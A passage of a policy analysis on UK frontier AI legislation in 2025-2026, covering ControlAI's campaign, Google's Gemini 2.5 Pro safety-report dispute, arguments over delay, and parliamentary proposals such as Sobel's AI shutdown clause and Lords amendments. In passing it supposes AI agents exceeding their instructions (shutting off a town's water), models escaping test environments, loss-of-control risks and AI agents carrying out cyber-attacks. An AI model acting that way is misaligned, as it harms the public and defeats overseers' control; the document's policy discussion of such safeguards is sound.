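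The timing suggests that neither polls nor signatures had much effect on the bill under Starmer. In 2025 ControlAI went from 16 supporters to more than 100, while the government went from promising a short bill within months to avoiding any commitment. Kendall effectively ruled out a general AI bill in about the same week that the Guardian reported the hundredth supporter. The campaign may still have had some effect, because ministers might have dropped the subject sooner without it. Better evidence of influence would be a minister citing the campaign as a reason to act, or Labour signatories voting against their own party, which signing the statement did not commit them to do.

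ControlAI also spoke mostly to people who could not introduce a government bill. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At DSIT alone, Google, including DeepMind, had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI chose to focus on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings with companies do not appear in these records. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that may invest in Britain, but by the time they decided what to do about the bill, they had heard from the companies it would regulate far more often than from its supporters.

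## The arguments against delay and the replies

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament kept asking why there was still no bill, although its signatures and polls did not oblige ministers to act. They argued that voluntary commitments had already failed, that Labour should keep its promise, and that waiting had its own disadvantages. They also said that a narrow law would cost little and that Britain's influence over AI would not last. The government and the AI industry had good answers to some of these points but hardly any to others.

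### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the voluntary commitments

The best-documented complaint about voluntary commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google released in March 2025. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ten months earlier, at the Seoul summit. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses the company of breaking the first and eighth commitments. In the first, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the eighth, they promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in the assessment.

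| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a safety report |
| 3 April | A Google product director says a report will follow the experimental stage |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not said whether AISI tested the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short safety report that does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | A longer version mentions outside testers but does not name them |
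| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes its letter, and Google says AISI received the model after release |

Google explained the missing report by saying it was running a limited trial of the model before the full launch. But by early April it had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, argues that a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. It asks the company to accept that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model, and when. The 63 politicians who signed included 14 MPs, and the rest were peers, including two bishops, and members of the devolved legislatures. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, warned of "a dangerous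 race" if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional.

Google denied breaking any promise. Its spokesperson said its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company then told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the March release.

Google has a reasonable defence on the first commitment. It says it ran its own tests before release, and the commitment neither requires a government to test the model first nor sets a deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI itself says only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment. Google's defence on the eighth is poor. It did not answer when Fortune asked about AISI's involvement for *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), and explained it only five months after the release. Giving AISI the model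 late is also hard to reconcile with the earlier Bletchley agreement on pre-release testing.

Nobody appears to have come to harm. In its longer report, Google found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking but judged that they were not yet dangerous. If Google had misjudged this, AISI would have received the model no earlier than the public, including criminals.

Google's statement also used AISI's name to reassure the public about a model that AISI had not seen before release. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, had warned of something similar that February, when the government renamed AISI. The group feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would make AI systems look ready when they were not, and said evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships.

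Other companies did no better, and Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had picked Google because it was close by. When the letter appeared, Elon Musk's company xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI published its report on a research tool 22 days late and declined to write one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". The commitments let each company decide which models they cover and when a model counts as released. These cases show that this is a basic weakness, and an Act could settle both questions.

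Ministers can reply that AISI has tested more than 30 models by consent, so most companies seem to co-operate most of the time. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has co-written a book chapter on UK AI regulation, thinks this could change as models become more dangerous. If AISI warns a company about a risk and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could help someone sue it for negligence, so the company might prefer not to ask AISI at all. Ritchie gives no example of a company reasoning this way. But the American request of September 2026 showed that co-operation can stop within days. The case for a legal duty to provide models is therefore strong, even if the voluntary system has worked better than its critics say.

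### The manifesto pledge

The simplest argument against delay is that Labour promised voters a law and should pass one. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney made this argument in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* in September 2025. Peter Kyle had said more than a year earlier that the government would "shortly launch a consultation". When Olney asked for a date, she got only general remarks about working with regulators.

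Labour's own side also argued against delay. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on a Labour news site, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and said it was time to deliver. It called for the bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. Labour's manifesto had promised neither, so the pledge supports only part of the article's proposal.

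Ministers did not deny having made the promise. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a minister gave the Lords the government's usual reply, that it would not speculate about future bills or confirm their timing. This explains only why ministers would not give a date. They could have argued that changes since 2024 had made the promise a mistake, but Ritchie thinks those changes have strengthened the case for a law. In 2024 that case relied on abilities that AI might have one day, but in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software.

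Kanishka Narayan gave a different answer at Labour's conference in September 2026. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because of its copyright law. Lawyers interviewed in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) disagreed. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their material without a licence, but the law does not forbid developers to train models.

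A recent court case also suggests that copyright law is a poor substitute for a frontier AI bill. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging that the company's image generator copied its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then rejected a further claim because the model did not store the photographs. On this reasoning, a company can train a model abroad and offer it to British users, which is how most frontier models reach Britain. Narayan's answer therefore fails. Olney and LabourList are right that the government owes voters the bill or an explanation, but the government's promise is not evidence that the law would be good.

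### Regulating AI by context

The government's better answer is that existing regulators should deal with AI in the settings where people use it. A minister defended this approach in the Lords on 16 July 2026, in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief. She said that AI could speed up drug discovery or give teachers more time with their pupils, and that "context-specific regulation" could take account of the issues in each sector. She added that the government would legislate where it needed to, as Parliament had done with the Online Safety Act.

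Regulating AI sector by sector is sensible for most uses. A solicitor can check a chatbot's summary of a lease, but the same rate of error could kill people if a hospital used the chatbot to choose drug doses. A single standard for the model would be too strict for the solicitor or too lax for the hospital. A medicines regulator also knows far more about drug doses than a new AI regulator would. In December 2025 Narayan told MPs that existing rules already covered AI sector by sector, and invited them to point out gaps in the Online Safety Act's treatment of chatbots (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*).

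The approach depends on regulators having enough staff, money and legal powers. One peer pointed out in July that the cyber security bill would already give regulators much more work, and asked whether they had the skills for it. The minister replied that regulators could recover more of their costs through fees, after consultation, and could ask the National Cyber Security Centre for advice. In 2024 the government set aside £10 million to build regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Fees may reduce that imbalance, but they do not help where no regulator is responsible. A witness told a parliamentary inquiry that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools.

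A larger problem is that some dangers do not belong to any sector. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack at home, no regulator supervises that use, and only the developer can build in a safeguard beforehand. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where drivers have to obey speed limits and manufacturers have to fit seat belts. The government could ask a few developers to make their models harder to trick into ignoring safeguards, or it could ask the same of thousands of businesses that use the models but cannot change them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point to Breese after AI agents carried out cyber-attacks in the summer of 2026. He said only the companies developing and deploying the agents could have changed the outcome.

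The government's policy seems to leave room for such a law. One written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, applies the point-of-use approach to most AI systems rather than all, so a few frontier models could be exceptions. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, a speaker in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 asked whether ministers would consider regulating AI at the point of development too. The context-based approach is a good reason not to copy the EU's much broader AI Act, but it doesn't explain why a handful of developers should have no legal duties.

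### The costs of waiting

Supporters of the bill also say that uncertainty harms business. In the July debate, a peer who advises a law firm said that regulating sector by sector denied investors and innovators "clarity, consistency and a coherent approach". The Tony Blair Institute wanted the government to publish a timetable for any later bill so that developers could plan. The Global Government Forum article says that public bodies, too, repeatedly raise questions about the legality of newer frontier models.

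There is little evidence that an Act would settle these doubts. In a Harris Poll survey of 500 chief executives in four countries, 26% of those in the UK said they had delayed an AI project because the rules were unclear or changing, according to Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation*. In France, which is covered by the EU's AI Act, the figure was 59%. The AI company Dataiku paid for the survey, and French executives may be more cautious, but the result counts against the view that passing a law ends uncertainty. A frontier AI bill would not clarify whether a GP may use a chatbot to write up patients' notes. It would mainly give certainty to the developers, who have kept releasing models without knowing their future duties.

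A better reason to act is that the government may otherwise have to legislate in a crisis. Ritchie predicts that every year until 2029 an AI incident will attract more public attention than Mythos did, and says Labour can act first or wait until events force it to. He compares AI companies to the banks before 2008, whose light regulation looked good for growth until the financial crisis. Iqbal Mohamed, opening the December 2025 debate, said that if Britain did not regulate AI at the right time "it might be too late" to bring it under control, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*.

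A law written in the weeks after an attack would probably cover little beyond that kind of attack, and companies and researchers would have almost no time to comment on it. Until Parliament passed it, ministers would have to rely on general laws. Buyers mentions the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make regulations in an emergency. These lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again, so the Act suits a flood better than a lasting change in how a company tests its models.

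Against this, the Tony Blair Institute paper warned the government in 2024 not to rush the bill, because researchers had not settled how to evaluate models or where to set thresholds. That was good advice at the time. But ministers then went two years without publishing the consultation that might have settled these questions. The risk of a crisis is a convincing reason to consult and draft a bill now, even for someone who would rather wait to introduce it.

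### The price of a narrow law

Supporters argue that a law covering only the most powerful systems would impose little burden. The LabourList article says that specialised AI tools could thrive under such a law. Ritchie proposes mainly to enforce the Seoul commitments, which most frontier companies have already accepted. In principle, a company that already keeps those commitments would have little extra to do.

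Industry's case is that delay itself is expensive. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that taking five years longer to roll out AI in Britain could cost the economy more than £150 billion. This says little about a bill that might delay a release by a few weeks. If the cost rose evenly over the five years, or 260 weeks, a delay of three weeks would cost:

£150 billion × 3 ÷ 260 ≈ £1.7 billion

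Even that estimate is probably far too high. It assumes that every use of AI would start three weeks later, but businesses could go on using the models they already have, and AISI could often run its tests while the developer was finishing its own. Microsoft also sells AI services, so it gains from a faster roll-out.

Jackson also mentions the fear that stricter rules could deter companies such as Google and Meta from expanding in Britain. This is hard to disprove, since companies rarely explain publicly why they chose one country over another. But if the law applied to any model offered to British users, a company could not avoid it by moving its researchers to Paris.

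The industry had more reason for caution in 2024. The Tony Blair Institute paper, to which Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, said that frontier systems then posed limited risks to cyber security and national security, and that these did not justify a restrictive approach. After Mythos, it is no longer safe to assume that the risks to cyber security are limited. Even in 2024, the paper supported binding duties on large developers.

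A narrow law would also not obviously need to wait for the copyright dispute to be settled. AISI can test whether a model helps people make weapons even if no one has decided who should be paid for its training data. Ministers might reply that Parliament would not let them keep the two issues separate. Centre Think Tank describes the Lords as "dissatisfied" when they stopped pressing for copyright protections in June 2025, and in July 2026 a peer was still asking for a law requiring AI developers to disclose their training data. Peers could try to add that requirement to any AI bill.

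But if ministers wrote the bill to cover only safety and security testing, most copyright amendments would fall outside its scope, although a duty to disclose training data might arguably fall within it. Ministers could expect a longer and angrier debate, but they might still be able to pass the bill. Copyright doesn't justify delaying a law on testing for more than a year.

### Early access to American models

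The law would cost much more if companies responded by launching their models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs the newest ones quickly, because defenders can use them to find security flaws before attackers do. In October 2026 someone used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Smith relies on a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to argue that "regulatory friction" is already delaying British access.

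GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or never arrived, and assesses the most likely reason from public sources.

| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
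| Longest reported delay to the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The UK's 7% is about 26 releases in eight years, and none of them was the most capable model of its time. In these percentages, a minor update counts as much as a major new model.

The researchers judged regulation the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. In nine others, they blamed causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases appear to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The researchers call their judgements tentative. They had to rely on public sources, and a company whose product is not ready has an obvious reason to blame the law.

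Regulation was probably the main cause of most of the delays, although the study cannot prove this for any particular model. A comparison between the EU and the UK gives this conclusion some support. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models, and the EU had more delays.

But the regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data, whereas a frontier AI bill would deal with safety testing. The closest comparison is the EU's AI Act, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it had delayed a release. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until a year later, after the study had ended. The study therefore provides very little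 evidence about what compulsory testing would do. John Lidiard, a co-author, said policymakers should consider possible delays when they design AI rules, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model in the study reached Europe on time. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle than European regulation. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected organisations. Ritchie argues that a regulator would give Britain more bargaining power in disputes over such controls. That is doubtful, since a British regulator could not have overruled them.

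He is more convincing on the value of early access. It helps when defence is easier than attack, such as when a company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. But making a virus is much easier than stopping one, so a country with the newest model might still be unable to protect itself from a pandemic. Early access could also help criminals inside Britain.

The fear of delay is a good reason to design the law carefully. Parliament could set a short, fixed period for testing. Officials could also publish clear guidance before the duties began, since slow guidance was probably one cause of the EU's delays. The fear would justify passing no law only if companies or the US government would cut Britain off in response. Ministers have suggested this could happen, but neither the GovAI study nor Smith shows that it would.

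### Britain's influence abroad

Some campaigners see a law as a way to influence other countries. Mohamed told MPs that while the United States and China raced to build the strongest systems, Britain could be the nation that kept AI "under human control". The LabourList article says that Britain is well placed to lead talks on an international ban on superintelligence because AISI has inspired similar bodies in the United States and China. Ritchie adds that a country with its own rules has more to offer in negotiations and better evidence of what works. Britain's advantage may not last, because AISI's expertise depends on access to new models and other governments are building up their own institutes.

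The government can reply that Britain already has influence without a law. In the July debate, the minister said that the UK had just co-ordinated a meeting of an international network of AI institutes, which share methods for testing models. Breese reports that Andy Burnham also plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to put AI "center stage" and then develop a global code. Officials abroad presumably listen to AISI because its tests are good, and a statutory footing would give them little reason to listen more carefully.

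The EU already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, so Britain would not be setting an example for Europe either. The British market is also much smaller than the EU's, which gives companies less reason to change their worldwide practices to comply with British law. A domestic law could still make Burnham's proposal more credible, since other governments may ask why Britain wants a global code for developers when it has not imposed any legal duties on them at home. But this is the most speculative part of the campaigners' case. AISI's influence is a better reason to guarantee its access to models than to rush through a whole system of regulation.

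### Present harms

Other critics want AI legislation but think the focus on frontier models distracts from harm already happening. In *AI Safety Summit*, Marsh criticised the British government for fully endorsing the idea of frontier risks at Bletchley Park. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, had recorded harmful automated decisions about welfare payments and credit scores.

On 1 December 2026, representatives of ten organisations, including Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, asked Burnham for a bill based on human rights. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) calls for legal duties at every stage of an AI system's development and use, a ban on technologies incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator. It describes discrimination in access to housing and welfare, and the use of AI without proper scrutiny in decisions about asylum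 seekers.

A frontier AI bill would do almost nothing for someone wrongly refused housing by a council's software. The software might be quite simple, and the company that made it might be far too small for the bill to cover. Supporters of a frontier bill can reply that Parliament could pass a separate law for such cases as well. The Tony Blair Institute paper said that a narrow bill should be only a first step, with a published plan for the remaining gaps.

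In practice, a narrow frontier bill and a broader AI bill compete for ministers' attention, and a government that had passed the narrow one might claim to have dealt with AI. Combining them is also risky, since the frontier bill had already stalled after ministers tied it to copyright. Separate bills seem better, provided that ministers commit to a date for the broader one. The objection about present harms therefore doesn't defeat the case for a frontier bill. It is more damaging to the context-based approach, because housing, welfare and asylum decisions are among the uses that existing rules are supposed to control.

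Present and future harms also overlap. One of Ritchie's examples of a harm that only developers can prevent is a model starting sexual conversations with children. This is a present danger, and a frontier AI bill could require developers to test for it before release.

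## Private members' bills and amendments to the cyber security bill

Because the government never introduced its frontier AI bill, supporters in Parliament had no text to amend. Some wrote private members' bills, which had almost no chance of becoming law. Others tried to add AI clauses to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that was very likely to pass. Ministers let the first of these clauses fall in June 2026 and refused in September to extend the bill to AI companies, but in October they proposed their own AI clause.

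### Lord Holmes's AI regulator

Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have required ministers to set up an AI Authority. Existing regulators would have kept their roles, but the Authority would have checked that they were taking account of AI and looked for gaps between their responsibilities. It would also have accredited independent auditors. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to let those auditors examine its systems, and to appoint an officer to ensure that it used AI safely and without bias. Anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, with an assurance that the owners had consented.

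These duties were much wider than those in Labour's manifesto. For example, a dental practice that used a chatbot to book appointments would have needed an AI officer. The bill was also weaker on frontier models, because it did not require audits to take place before a model's release and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024 and sent it to the Commons, where it fell later that month because Rishi Sunak had called an election. Holmes reintroduced essentially the same bill in March 2025, with Labour now in office. It lapsed when the session ended in April 2026, because private members' bills cannot be carried over into the next session. The government can ask Parliament to carry over its own bills, as it did that spring with the cyber security bill.

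### Alex Sobel's ban

In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, but would not affect businesses such as dental practices.

Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law, mainly because of parliamentary procedure. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills, and the 20 MPs who win a ballot near the start of the session get priority. Sobel introduced his bill four months into the session, so it is probably behind theirs. A bill that MPs have no time to debate can go forward only if no MP calls out "object". By early December the bill had not become law. Its practical use was to show how a ban might be worded in law and to give ControlAI a more definite proposal to put to MPs than its four-sentence statement.

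More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, also wrote to the government in September to press for action, and No 10 rebuffed them. A Prime Minister's office can easily turn down a letter because no minister has to defend the answer in Parliament, but a new clause to a government bill is harder to ignore.

### What the cyber security bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require organisations running essential services, such as energy, drinking water and health care, to protect their computer systems. It extends them to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. Twelve regulators, each with its own sector, would apply the rules.

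Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. They would have to report some serious breaches even if the service kept running. Data centres and digital companies would also have to warn customers likely to have been harmed.

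A water company might use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to manage its pumps. If the agent exceeded its instructions and shut off a town's water supply, the bill as first drafted would require the water company to report the incident. The developer of the underlying model would have no duty to report anything unless a regulator had designated it, even though it may be the only company able to find out why the agent shut off the supply.

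In January 2026, ministers told MPs that when deciding which sectors to include in the bill, they counted a sector's services as essential only if the failure of its computer systems "poses imminent threat to life to the British public". An MP quoted this test in June, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and argued that food shortages would pass it. A company that trains language models would probably fail it, at least until power stations and hospitals cannot run without its products. But the test does not fully explain the bill, which covers data centres and IT management companies mainly because other organisations depend on them. That reason could also apply to a few AI developers.

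The government introduced the cyber security bill in November 2025. A committee of MPs received 40 written submissions and examined the text in February 2026. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a submission from PauseAI UK and others from Microsoft, National Grid and several insurers, but none from ControlAI. The session ended before the Commons had finished with the bill, so the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). MPs next considered it on 16 June.

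### New clause 12

Sobel put his first proposal to that sitting, three months before he introduced his bill. New clause 12 would have let the government switch off an AI system that was already in use and causing a disaster.

The clause said that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre runs. It would not have created these powers directly, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never made the regulations. If ministers did make them, the Secretary of State would decide whether to order a shutdown, but the regulations could let somebody else, perhaps an official at the NCSC, take the practical steps to enforce it.

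Sobel, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, set three conditions for an emergency. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe all of them:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system.
2. An AI system run by a data centre caused this or contributed to it, whether it was acting autonomously or somebody was directing it.
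3. The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

An AI agent spreading through hospital networks and disabling equipment would meet these conditions, and so would a criminal gang using a chatbot to do the same. A chatbot that taught someone to make a nerve agent would not, because it would not have compromised a computer system.

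The clause also applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that provide essential services. It might well not cover an unreleased model that broke out of its developer's test environment, one of the cases that worries ControlAI most. The order would also work only on data centres that the British government could control. Sobel told MPs that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. The leading American models run largely on servers in the United States, where a British minister could only ask for help.

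Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would not have to approve the order, however, and the order would have no expiry date. Under ControlAI's draft bill, by contrast, emergency directions lapse after six months unless the Home Secretary renews them.

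Much of the clause was about preparation. Data centres that train or run AI systems would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. These preparations are the most practical part of the proposal, because an operator that has never tried to isolate one customer's AI system might otherwise have to turn off the whole building, including unconnected customers' machines.

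Failing to make these preparations would be an offence. The clause did not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order itself, though ministers could probably have covered that in the regulations. Officials who suspected an offence could close premises or turn systems off themselves.

Once officials had used their enforcement powers, the Secretary of State would have to give the operator written reasons and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original order immediately would apparently have no such right and would need to bring an ordinary judicial review. This seems to be a drafting mistake, because it treats an operator that co-operates worse than one that makes officials carry out the shutdown themselves.

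Finally, the government would have had to publish a report every six months on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". The reports would have required few resources and obliged ministers to say how serious they thought the danger was.

Eleven other MPs signed the clause. Seven were Labour, including John McDonnell, a former shadow chancellor, and Dawn Butler. Two were Conservatives, Sir Desmond Swayne and George Freeman, a former science minister. The other two were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed, both of whom had spoken in the December 2025 debate on AI safety. The signatories included MPs who rarely agree, such as McDonnell and Swayne, but there were few of them. No Liberal Democrat signed, although the party had proposed many other changes to the bill.

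### The vote that did not happen

MPs debated the clause on 16 June in a single group that ranged from election security to components made in China. Sobel sat in the chamber for two hours before he spoke.

MPs did not vote on new clause 12, and it did not become part of the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals that went to a vote, all of which the government defeated. One would have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology (77 votes to 255), another would have required a register of hostile states (151 to 258), and the third would have stopped Britain sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial (162 to 246). The bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

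Without a vote, it is hard to judge how much support the clause had. A vote would have shown whether Labour MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement were willing to oppose their own government. Sobel would almost certainly have lost, since the smallest of the three majorities was 84.

Amendment 6, in the same group, was more modest. It would have required the national team that receives reports of cyber incidents to share the technical details with AISI within 72 hours if it thought an incident materially involved machine learning. In the water company's case, AISI would have received whatever the company reported about its agent, but still nothing from the developer. The amendment would have named AISI in an Act of Parliament and given it a regular supply of information, but no new power over companies. It did not go to a vote either.

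In July Kanishka Narayan wrote to MPs to follow up on questions from the debate. Parliament's description of his letter mentions food, internet-connected components and protections in the bill, but not shutting down AI systems. He may have addressed shutdowns in the chamber, but they do not seem to have been what troubled ministers most.

### The Lords amendments

Peers had more time and proposed more amendments. Besides Lord Clement-Jones's clause to give AISI powers to set standards and inspect frontier systems, they proposed several ways to bring AI developers within the bill's scope.

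The simplest amendment, from Baroness Kidron and Clement-Jones, would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates, next to online search engines. They described it in their note as a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a bill means. If it had become law, companies that sell AI products would have had to manage security risks and report incidents like any other regulated digital company. Small companies are normally exempt from those duties. Another of Kidron's amendments would have ended the exemption for any company whose service AISI or the data protection regulator thought disproportionately dangerous for its size. That would have suited AI, because a start-up with 40 staff can release a very capable model.

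Kidron's "red lines" clause would have required AISI's approval before an AI product went on sale. It drew on an international appeal launched at the United Nations General Assembly. The clause's explanatory note calls the measures "not a ceiling but a floor". MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) described Kidron's test for AI services in the same summary as a government plan to let ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies that threaten national security, so a reader could easily have mistaken her test for government policy too.

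The government's own plan might still affect AI. An order to stop using a supplier's software could presumably cover a Chinese model that a power company had installed. However, the order would bind the power company, not the model's developer, which would only lose a customer.

Baroness Harding proposed a duty to report near misses. Regulated organisations would have to tell their regulator within 72 hours about any event that could have compromised their data or services but did not. If an engineer noticed that a water company's AI agent was about to close the valves and stopped it in time, the company would have to report it. AI developers learn a great deal from failures of this kind. A regulator might also learn from the reports that five companies had stopped the same agent in the same week, which no single company would know.

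Some amendments would have narrowed the bill. One from Lord Ravensdale, in UK Parliament's list of August amendments, would have stopped regulators from designating a company as a critical supplier solely because it served a single essential organisation. Regulators would also have had to consider how many organisations relied on the supplier and how easily they could replace it. This would have protected an AI developer with one customer in the energy industry, but not one whose model half the industry used. Clement-Jones wanted to exclude companies that merely develop, license, sell or support software from the rules for managed IT services, unless they had privileged access to a customer's systems. His amendment would have exempted a company selling an ordinary chatbot, but perhaps not one whose agents could reconfigure a customer's network.

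Peers examined the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, with more amendments still to come. A Grand Committee cannot vote, so a peer who wants to force a change has to wait for the later report stage. According to a report on 2 September, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who was taking the bill through the Lords for the government, refused to extend it to AI companies. Her refusal was consistent with the policy of regulating most AI where people use it. It also left a water company responsible for explaining the behaviour of an AI model built by someone else.

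On 7 September ITPro reported that peers were calling for emergency powers, such as an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems. Sobel's clause, which fell in the Commons less than three months earlier, was based on the same idea.

### The government's own clause

The government changed its position on 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber attacks and against "loss of control" risks, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and people cannot easily stop it. He said this included looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI risks that spread across organisations, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them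 out.

The statement appeared with the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which AISI and the NCSC issued jointly with two departments. The next day, Woollacott (2026) asked in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* whether the new pledges went far enough. Narayan had so far promised only to think about the bill.

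The amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper presented it as a way to learn from AI cyber security incidents, while Smith presented it as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world, backed by penalties.

These accounts can both be right. An Act often gives ministers a wider power than they say they need at first, because they do not want to return to Parliament when circumstances change. To find out why an agent shut off a town's water, officials would need the developer's records and probably access to the model. A power to get them could be drafted to apply only after an incident or at any time. Smith read the clause as applying at any time. She is a critic of the proposal, but her reading concerns what the clause would allow, and courts and future ministers would start from that too.

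The clause would reach AI developers through the bill's existing categories. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. She thinks this could also happen with a product built on an open-weight model. This would matter because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know that a British energy company is using it.

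The government could use this route to cover most of the leading companies without having to define frontier AI, which had been a problem for those who tried to write a frontier AI bill. A company would be covered because an essential service depended on it, rather than because its model had passed a threshold of computing power. The set of companies covered would be slightly different as a result. The developer of an older, cheaper model used in hundreds of hospitals would be easier to cover than the developer of the world's most capable model if no essential service had yet bought that model.

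Much depends on secondary legislation, which ministers would write after consulting the industry. The regulations would presumably have to specify what counts as an AI incident, which records companies must hand over and how quickly, and what kind of testing officials could demand. Ministers could make the regulations strict or weak, or choose not to make them.

| Proposal | Who could act | Against whom | When |
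|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's new clause 12 | The Secretary of State | Data centres running AI systems | In a catastrophic emergency |
| Clement-Jones's clause | AISI | Developers and operators of frontier systems | If a model posed a material risk to essential services |
| Kidron's red lines | AISI | Suppliers of AI products regulated as digital services | Before release in the UK |
| Government clause, as Smith reads it | Ministers | AI companies that supply essential services | At ministers' discretion |

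The government's October clause is much narrower than a frontier AI bill. Peter Kyle's version of such a bill would have required every developer of the most advanced models to provide them to AISI. The clause covers the security of essential services, so it would not obviously help with a model that could assist in making a biological weapon. It would not establish AISI in law. Nothing in either account suggests that companies would have a general duty to write safety plans or to hold back a model that failed a test.

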